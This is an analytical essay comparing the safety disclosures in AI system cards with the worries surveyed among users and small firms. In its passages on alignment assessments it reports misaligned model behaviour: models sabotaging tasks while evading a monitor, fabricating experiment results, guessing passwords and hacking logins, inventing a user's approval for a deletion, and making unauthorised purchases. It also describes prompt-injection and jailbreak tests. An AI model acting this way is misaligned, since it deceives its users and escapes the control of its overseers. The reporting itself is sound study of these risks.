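# What AI safety evaluations measure and what ordinary users want assured

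## What a safety disclosure is and whom it is written for

A safety disclosure is any document in which an AI developer tells outsiders how safe its model is. The best-known kind is the system card, a long report that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish when they release a model. It gives test results and describes the safeguards around the model. Developers have published system cards for large chatbots since 2023. The tests mostly cover dangerous abilities, resistance to misuse, and behaviour the developer did not intend.

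Suppose a shop owner wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions about their orders, which requires it to read names, addresses and purchase histories. The owner would like to know how often it will quote the wrong returns policy, where the customer records go afterwards, and who pays if it promises a refund the shop doesn't owe. If the chatbot runs on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, the model's safety document is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which is more than 200 pages long. The results begin with chemical and biological weapons. Later sections relevant to the owner cover attacks through outside content (starting on page 81) and factual errors (page 122). The table of contents has no entry for how long Anthropic keeps customers' data or who bears the cost of a mistake. The owner would have to look for that information in contracts and privacy terms.

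### Model, product and deployer

The shop's chatbot and the model described in the card are also different things. A model is the trained software that takes in text and produces text. A product is what a customer uses, and it combines a model with its standing instructions (the system prompt), the filters around it, and the files and tools it can reach. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the software company Red Hat, compares the model to an engine, which needs a chassis, wheels and steering to go anywhere. A deployer is a business that builds someone else's model into its own product or work. The software firm that sells the chatbot is a deployer, and so is the shop once it uses the chatbot with its own customers.

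Changing the parts around a model changes its behaviour, sometimes by a lot. In plain-language summaries of its cards, Anthropic (2026) reports how Claude Sonnet 5.5 handled requests on political topics in two settings. Through the API, the bare connection that developers build on, the model acknowledged other points of view 41.4% of the time. It did so 60.2% of the time on claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat site, where the system prompt includes an instruction to engage even-handedly. The shop's chatbot matches neither setting, because it has a prompt written by another company and a customer database that nobody at Anthropic has seen.

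A product can be safer or riskier than tests of its model suggest. Anthropic ran most of its tests of Claude as an agent (a model that takes actions, such as using websites or running code) without the extra safeguards in its products, so a finished product may resist attack better than the score suggests. But a deployer that adds a database or a browsing tool introduces risks that the score didn't cover. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports*, a July 2026 explainer from the AI Research Center, points out that the description of the model can stay accurate while the risks of the system change. A test of the model is therefore some evidence about a shop's chatbot, since a fault in the model tends to show up in products built on it, but readers can't work out the chatbot's error rate from the model card.

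### What developers test and what users ask

A pre-deployment evaluation is a test run on a model before its public release. A test by the model's developer is a first-party evaluation, and a test by anyone else is a third-party evaluation. Anthropic ran most of the tests of Fable 5.1 in-house, with contributions from outside groups such as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

Dangerous-capability evaluations measure whether a model could help cause mass harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. For the September 2026 card, Anthropic had specialists in biology and chemistry work out catastrophic scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. A score of 0 means the model adds nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, 2 means it saves an expert meaningful time, and 4 means it supplies insights that few experts could. The biologists' median score was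 2. They generally worked with an earlier version of the model without its safety training, because refusals would have hidden what the model can do.

Other tests measure resistance to misuse. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model give help that its developer trained it to refuse. One simple method is to keep trying. Anthropic had an AI model play a user who tried, over several messages, to get Claude Haiku 5.5 to break its rules on elections, which forbid things like spreading false information about how to vote. Through the API, Haiku responded appropriately throughout 99% of these conversations. Prompt injection is a related attack that targets the model's user. The attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that an AI agent will read, to try to make the agent act against its user's wishes. Anthropic's example is an email with hidden text telling Claude to forward the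 user's private messages. This risk matters to a shop whose chatbot reads customers' emails.

An alignment assessment tests whether a model deceives, oversteps its instructions or pursues aims its developer did not intend. In one test, the model gets an ordinary job together with a harmful side task, such as planting a hidden way into a computer system, and the testers count how often it completes the side task without an automated monitor catching it. Anthropic reports that when the monitor could not see the models' written reasoning, Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6% of the time on one version of this test and the more capable Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded 49% of the time. Alignment assessments also find less serious failings, such as a model claiming to have finished work it has not done.

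Much of this testing is based on the idea of catastrophic risk, the risk of very large loss of life or property. Some laws define it with numerical thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for such risks, uses the term more loosely for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems.

The shop owner's questions need three other terms. Reliability is how often a system correctly does what its user asked, and whether it signals when it has not. Data handling is what a company does with whatever users type or upload, including storage, training, staff access, sharing and deletion. Accountability concerns who must explain, put right or pay for harm that an AI system causes. The developers' tests partly cover the first two. Counting invented facts helps measure reliability, and testing for prompt injection is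 relevant to data handling because a successful attack can leak customer records. The tests have less to do with accountability, which depends on contracts and law. Prompting a model cannot establish who owes a customer a refund.

### From the model card to the system card

These documents descend from the model card, a record of one to two pages. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed that anyone who releases a trained model should attach one. It argued that people who wanted to use a model in a particular setting could not find out beforehand how it would fail there. For instance, commercial face-recognition systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women, and this became known only after release, when the people affected reported it.

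A model card would state what the model was for, how well it performed, and how its performance varied across groups of people and conditions of use. It would also list uses to avoid, an idea that Mitchell and colleagues took from the warning labels on food and toys. One of their sample entries reads "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens". They filled in two example cards, one for a model that detects smiles in photographs and one for a model that detects toxic comments. Their intended readers include engineers, policymakers, organisations deciding whether to adopt a technology, as the shop owner is, and "impacted individuals", who might use a card to pursue remedies.

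Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) then introduced a card for a whole system rather than a single model, because one model can do different work in different products. The card described the system that ranks posts in the Instagram feed, and Meta hoped that both experts and nonexperts would understand it. Meta later published 22 such cards for Facebook and Instagram, again with nonexperts in mind.

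The developers of large chatbots adopted the name but changed the purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, of March 2023, credits both model cards and system cards as inspiration. Its list of twelve risks opens with hallucinations (confident false statements) and includes privacy and overreliance, all of which concern ordinary users. But OpenAI said it focused on safety problems to "motivate further work in safety measurement, mitigation, and assurance", a message to other researchers. More than 50 experts helped probe the model, and the company conceded that its way of finding them probably favoured risks "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms". One outside group, the Alignment Research Center, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources on its own, and concluded that it probably could not yet.

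Four months later, seven companies promised the White House that they would report publicly on their models. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) says the companies acknowledged that users should understand the capabilities and limits of the systems they use. The reports were also to include the results of adversarial testing, and another promise named biological and cyber risks among the areas to test. One document now had to serve both people choosing a tool and people worried about weapons. The promise did not specify how much detail to give either group.

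In practice, developers' safety frameworks decided what a safety disclosure is and whom it is written for. A safety framework is a company's own policy on which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's framework dates from September 2023. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and the *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) came out with the framework's scorecard. The scorecard rated four categories of risk from low to critical, and OpenAI's rules allowed it to deploy a model only if the rating after safeguards was medium or below. GPT-4o scored low in three categories and borderline medium in the fourth, persuasion. A card built around a scorecard like this records a decision to release a model. Readers can use it to check whether the developer followed its own policy, though mostly specialists are equipped to do so.

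Anthropic's September 2026 card is organised similarly. It starts with tests under the Responsible Scaling Policy and explains how the new model changes the conclusions of Anthropic's latest risk report, a separate document that covers all of the company's models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that these reports are due every three to six months and go further than system cards by assessing the overall level of risk. Anthropic acknowledges that the policy is narrow in scope, and leaves other concerns to its usage rules and its research on societal impacts.

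So these documents now chiefly serve safety specialists and regulators, rather than people adopting a model. The change is one of emphasis, and *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) relays a concern that model cards, the older format, also suited practitioners and regulators better than the people a model affects. Developers still write for general readers too. Anthropic's plain-language summaries explain hallucination and prompt injection in everyday words, but they mostly condense the same tests. The summary for Sonnet 5.5 includes a sentence on data handling, which states that the training data may include material users have explicitly permitted for training, but nothing on who pays for a mistake.

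### Who reads them now

People who work on AI documentation disagree about whom it is for. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, collects comments on the subject. Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, had "a model's prospective user" in mind. The Association for Computing Machinery thought of experts and trained members of the community, Mozilla thought of regulators beginning an investigation, and the US Chamber of Commerce thought of the "average person". Researchers at Berkeley told the agency that long model cards and system cards were important but "are not serving the needs of users or affected people and communities".

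Regulators read a card to decide whether a developer has met its legal duties and whether to look further. Anthropic has a compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The card covers the thresholds in both that framework and Anthropic's own policy.

Independent evaluators have to judge whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusions and decide what to test themselves. Some study only the documents, without evaluating the models directly. For example, *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, assesses how transparent and checkable the reporting is. It compares the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google.

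Journalists and commentators must decide what to pass on and how much to trust it. TechSpot reported Fable 5.1's benchmark scores but warned that they were Anthropic's own and not independent proof of superiority. In *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz tries to be broadly readable but assumes some familiarity with system cards, and he advises confused readers to ask an AI model.

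Corporate buyers decide whether to buy, for which tasks, and where a person should check the output. Sidhpurwala and colleagues argue that performance results help a business decide where to put those checks, and that a list of known weaknesses shows it where to add its own safeguards. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* describes a buyer whose review team receives a full package of documents and may still not know which configuration the supplier will deliver, or whether the reported results apply to it. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) observes that developers may see model cards merely as marketing tools, so buyers also have to allow for salesmanship. Unlike a large company, which can send its questions back to the supplier, a shop with four employees has no review team and little leverage.

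Ordinary users make smaller decisions many times a day: whether to use the tool at all, what to tell it, and when to check its answer. They may or may not open a safety disclosure to help with these decisions.

People who accept this account of the documents still disagree about what developers should do. Some want disclosures to stay focused on catastrophic risk, where a mistake may be irreversible and outsiders have few other sources of information. Others want developers to rebuild them around reliability, data handling and accountability, because most people who rely on AI have decisions to make about those matters. A third group would keep the technical safety report for specialists and give users a separate document, possibly from a separate body.

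## What published pre-deployment evaluations contain

All three positions start from a view of what developers already test. The cards cover catastrophic risks at length, but the longest chapter in Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 is the alignment assessment. Parts of it are relevant to questions the shop owner might ask, such as whether the model reports a job as finished when it isn't.

### One card by page count

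Anthropic's contents list has seven chapters of results, which fill 192 pages between a short introduction and an appendix.

| Chapter | Pages | Share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Policy tests | 31 | 16% | Chemical and biological weapons, AI that speeds up AI research, catastrophe through misalignment |
| Cyber | 14 | 7% | Finding and exploiting software flaws, and the filters against misuse |
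| Safeguards and harmlessness | 18 | 9% | Harmful requests, child safety, mental health, bias, elections |
| Agentic safety | 13 | 7% | Misuse of agents, prompt injection |
| Alignment assessment | 49 | 26% | Deception, ignored limits, factual errors, evasion of monitors |
| Model welfare | 27 | 14% | Whether the model itself might have preferences or distress that matter |
| Capabilities | 40 | 21% | Coding, science, office and legal tasks, healthcare, languages |

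The two chapters most concerned with mass harm, on the Responsible Scaling Policy and on cyberattacks, take up 45 pages, a little under a quarter of the total. Tests closer to a user's own worries are spread across several places and take up 27 pages, the same as the chapter on model welfare. Nine of those pages cover prompt injection, seven cover bias and elections, about six cover child safety and mental health, and five cover honesty and factual errors. The capabilities chapter is also useful to buyers because it includes tests on legal work, office documents and health questions.

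Anthropic ran many of its tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable but with looser safeguards. The results for Mythos therefore describe Fable's underlying model without some of its filters. Anthropic gives only vetted people and organisations direct access to Mythos.

Page count is a poor guide to effort or importance. Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, in which one AI model probed Mythos 5.1 and another scored its behaviour, ran to about 4,100 sessions, and the results are mostly bar charts. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, spent roughly 74 hours trying to defeat Fable's cyber safeguards, and Anthropic covers this in one long paragraph. Cards also vary in length. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the card for the previous Fable model, gives that card's length as 319 pages, and the reviewer admits to skipping parts. The page count still shows what a reader would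 come across and how much other material surrounds it.

No heading covers data handling, but private data comes up in the tests as something an attacker might steal or a malicious user might gather. Anthropic mentions its own use of customers' data when describing its methods. To check that its cyber filters don't block legitimate work, it sampled traffic from two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. It says it did this in accordance with its Usage Policy, and for a related test it mentions an aggregation method "that preserves user privacy". A reader can infer that some real sessions end up in safety tests. In these descriptions, Anthropic doesn't say how long it keeps the sample or whether staff read any of it.

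In simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately throughout in 60% of cases (±14 percentage points) through the API without a system prompt, and in 94% (±7) on claude.ai. For child safety, the rates were 84% and 100%. Anthropic's reviewers noticed that the model sometimes validated self-harm as a way of coping, and the company added language against this to claude.ai's system prompt before launch. On page 68, the company encourages developers who use the API to add comparable protections, but a small firm building a tutoring app might never see that advice.

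Prompt injection results depend heavily on the attack. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, tried 1,804 attacks collected from public competitions. An attacker's chance of success against Fable 5.1 was 0.1% with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. In a harsher test, an automated attacker practised on the same 40 coding scenarios used in the test, and 57% of its attempts succeeded. Filters that scan incoming content for planted instructions reduced this to 13%. In 110 web-browsing scenarios with Anthropic's strongest protections switched on, no attack succeeded. Anthropic treats the 57% result as a stress test because real attackers rarely know their target so well.

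When a filter suspects that a request involves cyberattacks, Anthropic's system has an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead of Fable. In the harsher coding test, all the successful attacks happened when the older model answered, and none happened in the 2,826 requests that Fable answered directly. A customer who chose Fable for its resistance to attack would sometimes have been relying on a different model.

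### OpenAI's card by chapter

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out as a web page two days after Anthropic's. It has no page numbers, so this table counts numbered figures instead of pages in the test chapters before the one on dangerous capabilities.

| Chapter | What it covers | Numbered figures |
|---|---|---|
| Model safety | Harmful requests, users under 18, agents, images | 2 |
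| Robustness | Jailbreaks, prompt injection | 3 |
| Health | Medical answers, mental health, emotional reliance, self-harm | 0 |
| Hallucinations | Factual errors | 1 |
| Alignment | Ignored restrictions, deception, agents' mistakes at work | 15 |
| Monitorability | Whether a monitor can catch the model misbehaving | 20 |

Alignment and monitorability account for 35 of the 41 figures. That count understates the coverage of some other topics, because OpenAI put its results on teenagers, mental health and agents' mistakes in tables. The dangerous-capabilities chapter covers biology, chemistry, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, with a separate entry for each test.

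OpenAI also published a short *Safety overview* (2026), which lists seven "most important things to know". The first is Astra's ability to find and exploit security flaws. Jailbreaks, alignment and the monitoring of misbehaviour follow, and then the admission that Astra has become harder to monitor. Unauthorised purchases and lost data come sixth, and protections for under-18s come at the end of the seventh point. The overview doesn't mention factual errors, although Astra makes substantially fewer than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI left out this favourable result probably because it doesn't consider it a safety result.

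For that result, OpenAI tested Astra on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error, after removing identifying details. It checked whether Astra's reply contained any error and whether it repeated the flagged one. These are hard cases, and OpenAI warns against reading the results as an everyday error rate. A user can learn from them that Astra is more accurate than the last model, but not how often it is wrong in everyday use.

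OpenAI's tests of how its models respond to vulnerable users have become much more elaborate since its GPT-4 card of 2023. For Astra, a simulated user holds a long conversation and adapts to what the model says. OpenAI grades every reply against its policies, whereas in its standard tests it grades only the last one. These conversations cover mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance (unhealthy dependence on the chatbot). Separate tests for users under 18 cover six areas, including eating disorders, sexual content and dangerous challenges. Astra did better than Sol in all six, again on deliberately difficult examples.

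OpenAI's under-18 tests examine how the model treats a teenager. Anthropic allows only adults on claude.ai, and its child safety tests mostly examine whether the model would help someone exploit or abuse a child. Both kinds of test are worth doing, but a parent comparing the two companies' cards could easily mistake one for the other. A high score on one doesn't show how a model would do on the other.

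Results are easier to compare when the companies use the same outside test. OpenAI also had Gray Swan run its prompt injection benchmark. An attacker with 15 attempts per scenario had an 8.5% chance of success against Astra, down from 27.0% against Sol. Anthropic's figure for Fable 5.1 was 1.0%. The two tests used slightly different numbers of attacks, and Anthropic's result includes requests that its filters passed to an older model. Even so, a business choosing an agent to read its email could reasonably count the lower figure in Fable's favour.

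OpenAI has also revised the Astra card since release. Within four weeks, it corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because it had configured the original runs wrongly. It expanded its warnings about what the alignment tests can establish, and added appendices on two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. The corrections are to OpenAI's credit, but copies saved on the first day contain the wrong HealthBench scores.

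### Reliability under other names

Two headings in Anthropic's contents list use the word "reliability", and both refer to whether readers can trust the alignment assessment's findings. Many of the results on the model's own reliability are in the same chapter under different headings. OpenAI's alignment chapter has a similar mixture.

| What a user might ask | Where the test is | Finding |
|---|---|---|
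| Does it claim to have finished work when it hasn't? | Anthropic, "Misleading users" | Mythos 5.1 did this less than earlier models |
| Does it respect limits I set? | Anthropic, "Inappropriate uncooperative behavior" | Mythos 5.1 ignored explicit limits less than recent models |
| Does it admit that a tool isn't working? | OpenAI, "Avoiding Deceptive Interactions with Users" | Sol failed to admit it ten times as often as Astra |
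| Does it try passwords nobody gave it? | Anthropic, "Training data review" | Every Claude model tested did, in every run |
| Will it repeat falsehoods if a business tells it to? | Anthropic, "Honesty and hallucinations" | Mythos 5.1 did so more readily than other recent models |

Developers' reasons for running these tests differ from a customer's. OpenAI explains that a model that misrepresents its work is harder for people to supervise, and that such deception may be a sign of a wider tendency to put finishing the task ahead of safety. A customer needs to know whether the model's report of its work is true, and the same test can partly serve both purposes.

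An example from Anthropic's card shows how the purposes differ. In a chat where it could not run code, an early version of Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and produced two candidate strategies. It then reported that "in my runs v2 wins decisively", although it had run neither. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, and the translation described the passage as a made-up summary of an experiment. The company presents this as evidence about what the model knew. Knowing fabrication and an honest mistake are very different findings for an alignment researcher, but the person who wanted a better game would have lost the same amount of time either way. Tests for deception can therefore miss honest mistakes, which may well be more common.

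The results are also hard to turn into a frequency. In Anthropic's behavioural audit, the judging model scores each session out of 10, and most scenarios are artificial and extreme. Anthropic says the scores are useful mainly for comparing models. It does give one rate for false reports. In 0.18% of attempts at training tasks, Mythos 5.1's final report contradicted what the model had done. But the automated check flagged only clear-cut cases, so the true rate is probably higher, and customers' tasks differ from training tasks.

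The closest figure to an everyday rate of misbehaviour in either card comes from an OpenAI simulation. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had Astra redo the last step of each while an AI model imitated the software tools' responses. An automated monitor graded any misbehaviour from 1 to 4. OpenAI emphasises grades 3 and above, where Astra received 34 flags and Sol received 73. In a short paragraph after discussing those cases, it reports that the monitor flagged 13.62% of Astra's tasks, about one in seven, at grades 1 and 2. Its examples of minor misbehaviour are overstating confidence and overclaiming success. The one-in-seven figure may be the most useful number in the card for someone deciding how closely to check a coding agent's work, but AI company staff are unusual users, the monitor makes mistakes, and the minor flags also cover other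 kinds of behaviour.

OpenAI's tests of agents in simulated workplaces come closest to addressing a small business's worries about money and records. The agent used email, messaging, sales and project software for jobs that OpenAI made confusing on purpose, with ambiguous instructions and files that looked alike. By default, the agent has a confirmation policy, which sets out when it should stop and ask for approval. With that policy, 3.0% of Astra's runs led to some unintended outcome, compared with 8.0% for Sol. The rate was 4.3% for unauthorised transactions, 4.5% for leaked data and zero for destructive actions such as deleting files. Without the policy, unauthorised transactions rose to 6.8%, but leaks were about the same, at 4.3%. Perhaps an agent that attaches the wrong file doesn't ask for approval because it doesn't detect the mistake. If so, approval prompts protect a business owner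 better against bad purchases than against data leaks.

Anthropic found that some of its training tasks gave the model a login screen without login details and rewarded it for guessing common ones. It noticed this during training and built a test from tasks without that fault. Mythos 5.1 and every other Claude model tested tried to guess the login details every time, and in about 20% of runs Mythos also tried what Anthropic calls "more egregious" hacks. Anthropic then examined all its computer-use training tasks and found that around half rewarded hacking or left openings for it. It removed those tasks from future training runs, but Fable 5.1 had already learned from them. A business that lets Fable operate an office computer would want to know about this habit, but would have to look for it in a section on training data.

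Some findings come from ordinary work inside Anthropic. In one case, a system required a user's explicit approval before a deletion, and Fable 5.1 supplied a quotation the user had never written. In a few others, the model replaced an internal web address with a slightly wrong one. Anthropic found behaviour like the false quotation in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. That rate is low, but Anthropic's staff use the model with more monitoring than most small businesses could arrange.

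### Other developers' documents

Other companies' cards focus on different topics. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, reviewed documents on five leading models of late 2025. Google's for Gemini 3 had detailed sections on training data, architecture, sustainability, safety tests and the severe risks of the most capable models. Meta's for Llama 4, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, stressed its environmental footprint, safeguards and critical risks. xAI's for Grok 4.1 concentrated on refusals, resistance to attack and knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses. They judged that OpenAI's GPT-5 card had the most extensive safety tests and that Anthropic's for Claude 4.5 gave the most system-level detail. The energy and sustainability sections concern neither catastrophic risk nor the individual user.

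The same researchers looked at 100 model cards on Hugging Face, where many smaller developers publish. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, test metrics and computing requirements. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation, often only in general terms. The cards used 947 different section names, and information on how to use the model appeared under 97 of them. A shop owner comparing two free models would have trouble finding the same information in both.

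Mamirov and colleagues then built an automated system to score the documentation of 50 models. For each item on a checklist, it searched the web for published material, and three language models voted on whether the developer had covered the item in detail, mentioned it or left it out. Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI reached about 80%, while most developers scored below 60%. The models lost the most points on deception, hallucinations and child safety. Together they lost 124 of a possible 200 points on hallucinations, so documentation often lacks information about wrong answers, at least outside the leading companies.

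The checklist is itself biased. It assigns 5% of the score to biological and similar weapons, 5% to cyber risk, 4% to hallucinations and 2% to privacy risks, and no item covers who pays for mistakes. A developer could omit privacy and still score 98%. Because of this low weight, privacy could account for at most 100 lost points across the 50 models, too few to rank among the three largest losses. The number of subsections is also inconsistent, at 23 in the text and 36 in the published table. The scores are fair evidence that documentation is patchy, but they cannot show that privacy is less neglected than hallucinations.

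### What developers report and what outsiders test

Outside researchers do cover some of what developers leave out. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, compared 186 reports that developers published when they released a model with 248 later sources, of which 211 came entirely from outsiders. The study, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, scored the reporting on seven subjects:

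- bias and stereotypes
- sensitive content, such as hate speech
- unequal performance for different groups of people
- environmental costs
- privacy and data protection
- financial costs
- the working conditions of people who prepare data and moderate content

Reuel and colleagues found that developers' reports on these subjects were sparse and often superficial, and that reporting on environmental impact and bias had declined over time. Outside evaluators covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously than developers did.

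Part of that contrast comes from how the researchers gathered their material. They included developers' release documents regardless of content, but found outside studies by searching for each of the seven subjects and kept only peer-reviewed ones. A paper on bias will naturally cover bias in more depth than a general report on a new model. The decline over time is stronger evidence, because it comes from comparing developers' reports with earlier developer reports. The search ended in October 2025, so the study cannot show whether the 2026 cards reversed the trend. It also measures how fully developers report, not whether their tests are sound.

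The study fits the shop owner's questions only loosely. Its seven subjects do not include reliability or accountability. They do include privacy, which Reuel and colleagues define as the risk that a model memorises personal information and leaks it. This risk is a property of the trained model, and a researcher can test it by prompting. Data storage, staff access and deletion are company practices, and a developer could get a perfect privacy score in this study without publishing anything about them. This definition is reasonable for a study of models apart from any product, but customers may mean something different by "privacy" than researchers do.

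The researchers excluded joint evaluations with bodies such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute because these concentrate on subjects like biosecurity. The study therefore doesn't measure how much attention developers give to social impacts relative to catastrophic risk. If a developer cut its reporting on bias, the study can't show whether it did so to make room for weapons tests.

Outsiders also cannot fill every gap. They can test a released model for bias, but only the developer can say with authority where the training data came from, what the training cost and how it treated its content moderators. Outsiders also cannot check most data handling, since access to a chatbot does not let a researcher see what the company deletes. Reuel and colleagues interviewed commercial and non-profit developers about what they choose to report. The developers gave such disclosures low priority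 unless they helped to get a model adopted or met a legal requirement. If commercial developers respond to what helps adoption, their customers' demands can influence what they disclose.

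## What users and small businesses say they want assured

The shop owner's questions are common ones. In surveys from 2025 and 2026, AI users and people who run small firms often rank wrong answers and data security among their top worries, with legal liability somewhat lower. The general public worries most about jobs, which no test of a model can settle. When pollsters ask Americans directly about extreme risks, large majorities are concerned about those too. The rankings change with the question and with who answers it, sometimes greatly, so a percentage means little on its own.

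### Interviews with Claude users

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports on interviews that a version of Claude conducted with 80,508 people in 159 countries. Anthropic invited everyone with a claude.ai account to take part during one week in December 2025. The interviewer asked what people hoped AI would do for them, then whether AI could develop in ways that went against those hopes or their values. People answered in their own words, and Claude sorted the answers into categories, with some answers counting towards more than one.

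| Concern | Share of users | What the category includes |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliability | 26.7% | Invented facts, fake citations, time spent checking |
| Jobs and the economy | 22.3% | Unemployment, inequality, stagnant wages |
| Autonomy | 21.9% | AI deciding without oversight, people becoming passive |
| Cognitive atrophy | 16.3% | Losing skills by relying on AI |
| Governance | 14.7% | Missing laws, unclear liability, weak democratic oversight |
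| Misinformation | 13.6% | Deepfakes, propaganda |
| Surveillance and privacy | 13.1% | Mass surveillance, tracking, exploitation of data |
| Malicious use | 13.0% | Scams, hacking, weapons |
| Meaning and creativity | 11.7% | AI replacing creative work or a sense of purpose |
| Too much restriction | 11.7% | Blocked requests that were legitimate |
| Wellbeing and dependency | 11.2% | Loneliness, compulsive use |
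| Sycophancy | 10.8% | AI that agrees when it should push back |
| Existential risk | 6.7% | Uncontrollable AI, extinction |

Unreliability came first even though the question was about how AI might develop, not its present faults. Over the whole interview, 37% described unreliable output as an obstacle to good decisions, and about four in five of those had experienced it themselves. Nearly half of all lawyers had experienced it. Worries about losing work were much more speculative, since 18% of users mentioned displacement but only 4% had seen it happen.

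Nearly a fifth of users also worried that AI wasn't saving them time, partly because they had to check its work. Self-employed people, including small business owners, were the most likely to mention both saving time and losing it. An error rate matters to a small business partly because it determines how much checking someone has to do.

The shop owner's other questions are harder to isolate in these figures. Anthropic grouped unclear liability with missing laws and weak democratic oversight, so at most 14.7% of users raised liability. The privacy category includes people who were thinking about governments rather than chatbots. "Malicious use" covers everything from scams to biological weapons, so catastrophic risk is hard to separate out too. At most a fifth of users raised either malicious use or existential risk.

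More users complained that AI is too restricted than mentioned existential risk. Those who complained might not be reassured that a model refuses nearly every harmful request unless the developer also shows how often it refuses harmless ones.

These percentages count mentions, and the most common worry may not be the most strongly felt. People often mentioned unreliability alongside other concerns, whereas worry about jobs best predicted how someone felt about AI overall. The sample consists of people who found Claude useful enough to keep using and were willing to be interviewed by it. Concerns also varied by region, with 17% of users in Western Europe raising surveillance or privacy, compared with 7% in East Asia.

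### The American public

Anthropic (2026) also paid for a survey that reached people who don't use AI, the first round of a series called the Anthropic Public Record. The polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025, and weighted the answers to match the population. Respondents marked which of 20 possible harms concerned them personally and rated their worry on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted anyone who was at least "somewhat worried".

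Job loss was the most common worry in every state, cited by 64% of respondents nationally. Cognitive dependency, or losing the ability to think for oneself, followed at 56%, and misinformation at 52%. No other harm worried a majority, but every harm on the list, including the more extreme ones, worried at least a quarter of respondents. Respondents cited criminal use, surveillance and terrorism more often than AI "going rogue". The survey therefore gives little support to the idea that the public cares only about everyday problems.

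Respondents gave a different set of priorities when the subject was what to do. YouGov asked how heavily the government should be involved in eight areas. On privacy, 56% wanted more than a minimal role, followed by 52% on child safety and 49% on liability for harm. Respondents also picked the three measures that would do most to ensure that AI benefits humanity:

- holding AI companies legally liable for harm (47%)
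- putting safety ahead of growth (44%)
- independent watchdogs with real power (29%)
- slowing AI development for safety (27%)

Liability is popular here, probably because it is a remedy that applies to many harms. Someone who fears scams, wrong medical advice or leaked records can want the company to pay in all three cases. The preference for courts and watchdogs also fits with the finding that only 15% of respondents trust AI companies to make decisions about the technology.

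Independent polling also found concern about data. *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), from the nonpartisan Pew Research Center, reports a survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026. Pew asked them how the increased use of AI would affect the security of their personal information. 71% expected it to become less secure and 3% more secure. The question covered AI in general, so the 71% includes people worried about hackers or their employer as well as those worried about what a chatbot company stores.

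Pew's results on accuracy are more favourable to AI. Pew asked chatbot users whether the tools helped or hurt how informed they were. Users who said the tools helped made up 28% of all adults, while those who said the tools hurt made up 5%, or roughly one chatbot user in ten. Wrong answers can be a common complaint even when the benefits outweigh them. This kind of question probably understates the problem, because users can't report errors they never noticed.

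### Small firms

The survey closest to the shop owner's situation comes from the Federation of Small Businesses (FSB), a British membership organisation that lobbies for small firms. The FSB asked small firms about their use of AI and their concerns about it. According to Caterer Licensee's *Trust Gap Threatens £42bn AI Opportunity, FSB says*, the most common concern was inaccurate responses (54%), followed by security and the abuse of firms' intellectual property (39% each) and a lack of transparency about how developers train their models (38%). Legal liability worried 30%, and 27% were unsure how to use AI legally, ethically and responsibly.

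The percentages add up to far more than 100, so owners could evidently choose several concerns. An article on the federation's full report, *The Confidence Code*, specifies that "security" means data security (Caterer Licensee's *Burnham Government's AI Reset Must Build Trust in AI Among Small Firms*). Overall, 92% of firms had some concern about AI's risks, up from 73% in 2023, while the share using AI rose from 20% to 55%. The federation has a reason to emphasise these issues because it is campaigning on them, including for standard model cards.

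The US Federal Reserve Banks' *2026 Report on Employer Firms* draws on a survey of 6,525 US firms with 1 to 499 employees, conducted between September and November 2025. The banks recruited firms through business groups and mailing lists instead of drawing a random sample, then weighted the results. In an optional set of questions on AI, they asked firms which challenges they had experienced. Among firms already using AI, 46% chose accuracy, 43% adapting the tools to their needs, and 28% data security and privacy.

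Liability and intellectual property are missing from that ranking because the survey didn't offer them as answers. The Federal Reserve Banks' *2025 Small Business Credit Survey Questionnaire* (2025) lists cost, training time, adapting tools, data security and privacy, accuracy, and ethical or social concerns, so a firm worried about being sued would have had to write that in under "other".

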